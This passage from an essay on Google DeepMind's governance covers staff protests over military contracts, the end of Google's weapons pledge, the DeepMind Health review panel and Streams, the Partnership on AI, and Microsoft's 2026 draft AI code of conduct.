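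The staff did not get the contract cancelled, and Google fired more than two dozen employees who protested against Nimbus in 2024. The staff lost that year even though they could cite a published limit, which employees did not have when they won in 2018. Two disputes are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the bargaining power of Google's staff mattered more than the published limit.

### The end of the weapons pledge

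On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports the company's reasons, which Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave in a post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to create AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the promises. Its reasoning could justify some military work, but it does not explain why Google could no longer exclude weapons. According to Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner told colleagues that this could not be true.

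The practical change came in 2026. TechSpot reported that Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, told a staff meeting in January that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a US government announcement of 1 May that named Google among eight companies with agreements on classified networks.

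*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the contract says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful.

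Google might have been able to reconcile such a contract with its 2018 exclusions, because the principal purpose of a general model like Gemini is not to injure anyone. Reconciling it with the seventh objective, in which Google promised to work to limit harmful uses, would have been much harder. Turner says Google accepted that it had no veto over how the Pentagon used the models.

Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had eventually signed, a quarter of the number who signed over Maven. DeepMind's staff in Britain began campaigning for a union, which Fortune (2026) said would be the first at a leading AI laboratory. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and says senior policy staff never answered him. Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, also resigned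 that month. Collins (2026) quotes his letter to colleagues, and both the article and the letter are titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass".

Google did not back down. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that staff had less influence than in 2018 because layoffs had weakened their position and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Google could now also say that it was doing what its competitors did, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. Anthropic, the one large AI developer that refused, lost its military business, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".

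More people left in October. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had left earlier that month, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts the same way and that the process includes its AI Principles. Both statements appear in a Chinese account of the BBC's report, 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I Am Ashamed of My Work").

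Liguori spoke out even though her contract barred her from criticising Google, a restriction she understood to last for life. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that her protest helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

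## Did DeepMind give outsiders a say in its own work?

DeepMind sought outside advice more openly than most companies and sometimes acted on it, but none of its advisers could overrule it. Suleyman had written that progress required new ways of making decisions that include the public directly. In 2018 DeepMind met that condition only if consultation is enough, because members of the public had no power to change or stop its decisions.

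### The ethics unit and the citizens' jury

DeepMind Ethics & Society opened in 2017 with eight staff, hoped to triple in size within twelve months and expected to publish its first papers in 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). It is unclear whether it met either target.

Outside experts called Fellows advised the unit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics quoted a passage in which DeepMind said it wanted them to provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" for its research. In its review of the year, DeepMind named five of them: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate specialist Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and the researcher James Manyika. They were eminent specialists rather than ordinary citizens, and they advised on the unit's research, not DeepMind's products.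 Manyika later joined Google and co-wrote the 2025 post published when Google ended its weapons pledge.

DeepMind reached a wider audience by supporting a lecture series at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, but attending a lecture did not give people a say in DeepMind's decisions. The Royal Society (2017) announced the series the day after the ethics unit opened, and Hassabis gave the first talk on 30 April 2018. Starting with the basics made sense because, according to the Royal Society's *You and AI*, only one in ten people in Britain recognised the term "machine learning".

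A citizens' jury came closer to what Suleyman had proposed. In such a jury, a small group from the general population hears experts, discusses a question and gives a verdict. The RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a separate charity that works on social policy, organised the jury. It first planned several juries, on criminal justice and democratic debate, but its *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019, describes only one, on computer systems that make or inform decisions about people. DeepMind commissioned and paid for the jury but took no part in designing or running it.

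A market research company recruited between 25 and 29 people who broadly reflected the population of England and Wales. They met on four days over several months of 2018 to decide "under what conditions, if any" it is appropriate to use such systems. Experts showed them examples from recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. The jurors broadly supported automation in the National Health Service, which they trusted, but worried that patients' data might influence insurance claims. They wanted independent audits, a legal right to an explanation and a right of appeal. They also suggested questions for other citizens to ask, including "Who's profiting?" and "Who is determining the ethical standards?"

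Those would have been good questions for DeepMind, but the jurors were considering automated decisions in general, not a choice the company faced, so they could not change or stop any of its work. The RSA's report also came out almost a year after DeepMind had given up its main health product. In the foreword, the RSA's chief executive, Matthew Taylor, wrote that major technology companies needed to build this kind of public deliberation into their governance. Taylor also sat on the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work.

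### Streams and the Royal Free

The health work is a better test, because outsiders examined a product that hospitals were using. Streams was an app that alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, sudden damage that stops the kidneys working properly. The condition has few early symptoms, so hospitals detect it mainly through blood tests, and busy staff had to keep checking whether the results had arrived. Streams, which did not use AI, sent alerts from a standard NHS algorithm to their phones.

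DeepMind began work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, in July 2015. The trust gave it the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. According to TechCrunch, DeepMind also applied that year for ethical approval to use AI on the records, though it has always maintained that it never used AI on them. The terms of the deal caused controversy when fuller details emerged in May 2016.

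In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it supplied records to test the Streams app before its full launch. Patients would not have expected the trust to use their records this way. The ruling was against the Royal Free because the trust legally controlled the data and DeepMind only processed it on the trust's behalf. DeepMind still accepted some blame. It said it had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians, not as something that should be accountable to patients and the public, and added, "We got that wrong". In 2018 the law firm Linklaters audited the Royal Free's use of Streams and found it lawful, with some improvements still to make.

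Suleyman therefore had recent experience of the fault he criticised in his essay, the tendency of technology companies to settle problems alone.

### The Independent Review Panel

DeepMind had already appointed outside critics. It announced the Independent Review Panel when it launched its health business in February 2016, three months before the controversy over the Royal Free. The panel had nine members, including Taylor and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it. Suleyman wrote that he had known none of the members before their appointment, and that he wanted people who would "yell at us".

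The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. Members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They had £50,000 a year to spend on staff and outside experts, and could hire without DeepMind's approval. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. Huppert wrote that they had "almost unfettered access" to DeepMind Health's work. These were unusual rights for outsiders to have inside a company, but while the panel could recommend that DeepMind change or drop a project, it could not require it to.

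Criticism still had some effect. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) revisited the concerns it had raised a year earlier. The table lists four of them.

| Concern in 2017 | What DeepMind Health did | The panel's view in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little work with patients and the public | Held events, set up a patient group and drafted a set of values with the public | A "radical transformation", but with no cohesive plan for following it up |
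| Minor security weaknesses | Fixed some and planned to fix the rest | DeepMind had dealt with them |
| Staff might ignore alerts if they received too many | Began to match alerts to each person's role | Good progress, but DeepMind should keep watching |
| The public feared that Google would get patients' data | Little to explain its relationship with Google | The gap was as conspicuous as before |

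DeepMind came closest to including the public directly through its work with patients. From August 2017 it held interviews, focus groups and workshops, followed by a day-long summit in January 2018. Patients, carers, members of the public and health workers helped to write the values at these events. All the groups put transparency first, and they cared more about learning what DeepMind planned to do next than about seeing its contracts. The panel called patients' part in a breast screening project "exemplary".

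The panel also found that the standing group of more than 50 patients and carers lacked ethnic and social diversity, and that its members were not always sure of their role. DeepMind paid them in shopping vouchers rather than cash, which the panel thought was hardest on the poorest. The panel suggested that DeepMind consider giving patients a voice in its leadership team and, in time, a formal advisory board. Either change would have brought patients closer to the company's decisions, but would not have given them a veto.

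The panel became less independent in 2018. Its members had worked unpaid, which they thought could not last as the job grew, so they proposed a fee of £6,157 a year. Under the new terms, the panel's chair and a representative of DeepMind Health would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, would make the final decision. This gave him a veto over who would judge his work. The panel also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. There are practical reasons for all these changes, and the panel accepted the terms.

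### The warnings about monopoly and Alphabet

The 2018 report is best known for finding that DeepMind Health might come to "exert excessive monopoly power". The panel meant that hospitals could become so dependent on DeepMind's systems that they would have to keep them even when this no longer made clinical or financial sense. TechCrunch reported that DeepMind was supplying Streams almost free for the first five years, which would help it win customers before they had to think about the cost of leaving.

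But the panel was describing a risk, and it also gave reasons for optimism. DeepMind had adopted an open standard for exchanging medical records, so that other companies' software could work with Streams. It planned to build many of the app's features as modules that a hospital could easily replace.

The panel asked whether Alphabet, the holding company that owns both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. It also asked whether a new chief executive could abandon the commitments that went further than the law required. The panel recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

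The panel paid particular attention to a statement on DeepMind Health's website that patients' data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The breast screening project was already going to use Google's cloud, which some people might regard as a breach. The panel thought the cloud was secure, but urged DeepMind to explain the promise in simple language.

### The move to Google

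Five months later, Alphabet's reorganisation made these questions urgent. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* on 13 November that the Streams team would join Google and that Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon, would lead it from London. They wanted Streams to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere", and Google had the scale to make that possible. They did not mention the panel or any consultation with patients about the move.

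Critics called it a broken promise. Hassabis and colleagues had tried to answer this in advance, writing that patients' data would remain under the "strict control" of the hospitals, which would continue to make all decisions about its use. This is a good answer to the fear that Google would combine medical records with its advertising data. The panel had seen no plan to do that, and the contracts it had read clearly restricted how DeepMind could use the data. But it doesn't show that DeepMind kept its promise as worded, because once Google ran Streams, the app was a Google service that could not work without patients' data.

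The move also ended the panel, as Research Professional News reported that month. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had overseen DeepMind Health "as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. That is a reason to appoint more members from other countries or set up similar panels elsewhere, rather than to have no panel. The members had already written that their principles should apply across the world.

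Relations may have been worse than the annual reports suggested. In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that members had questioned whether they were getting enough information, whether their recommendations had any force and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Engadget does not say how many members complained, or when. The complaint about information is hard to reconcile with Huppert's praise for the access they had in 2017, but the panel had already raised doubts about independence in public. Google had talked of restructuring the panel but apparently decided to disband it instead, in the same month that it dissolved its own ethics council.

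### The Partnership on AI

Non-profits had a more formal position in the Partnership on AI, where they held as many board seats as the companies. Suleyman had written that its design would let activists and technologists take part "on an equal footing". But Horvitz, who chaired the board in December 2020, came from the industry. He had begun as co-chair with Suleyman.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. It also said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically.

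The two sides also disagreed about policy. Access Now wanted governments to ban facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance. Its leaders concluded that the Partnership was unlikely to support a ban, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). A group that wants a ban will probably be disappointed by any body in which sellers of the technology hold half the seats, so the resignation does not prove that more moderate members had no influence. The resignation also reflects the judgement of only one organisation after a short stay.

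Still, Access Now described the failure that matters most for Suleyman's claim. Equal seats gave non-profits a share in running the Partnership, but its companies could still ignore its recommendations. Two of its founders, Amazon and IBM, retreated from facial recognition in 2020, though only after outside audits and street protests.

### Suleyman's code of conduct at Microsoft

After leaving Google, Suleyman described in *The Coming Wave* (2023) how attempts to put DeepMind under outside oversight had failed. He now runs Microsoft AI, which develops Microsoft's own models and published a draft code of conduct for them on 14 September 2026.

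Most of the rules apply to the models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. The overriding aim is for humans to "retain meaningful control over AI". Legassick and Harding similarly wrote in 2017 that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control". Neither phrase specifies which humans should have control, so a company can satisfy both by keeping control itself.

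Microsoft gave outsiders some part in writing the code. It consulted experts in law, ethics, philosophy and other fields, as well as focus groups from the public, and then invited comments from anyone for six weeks. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reports that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide its models from 2027. The public has no power over the revision, though, because Microsoft decides which comments to accept.

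When he released the draft, Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that AI companies should disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further and committed his company to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Suleyman said the industry had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, define what its evaluators would do, choose a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

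DeepMind Health had dealt with the first two of these on a small scale in 2016 by finding nine outsiders and giving them access and a budget. The panel ended because the company it reviewed could close it, a problem Suleyman did not list.
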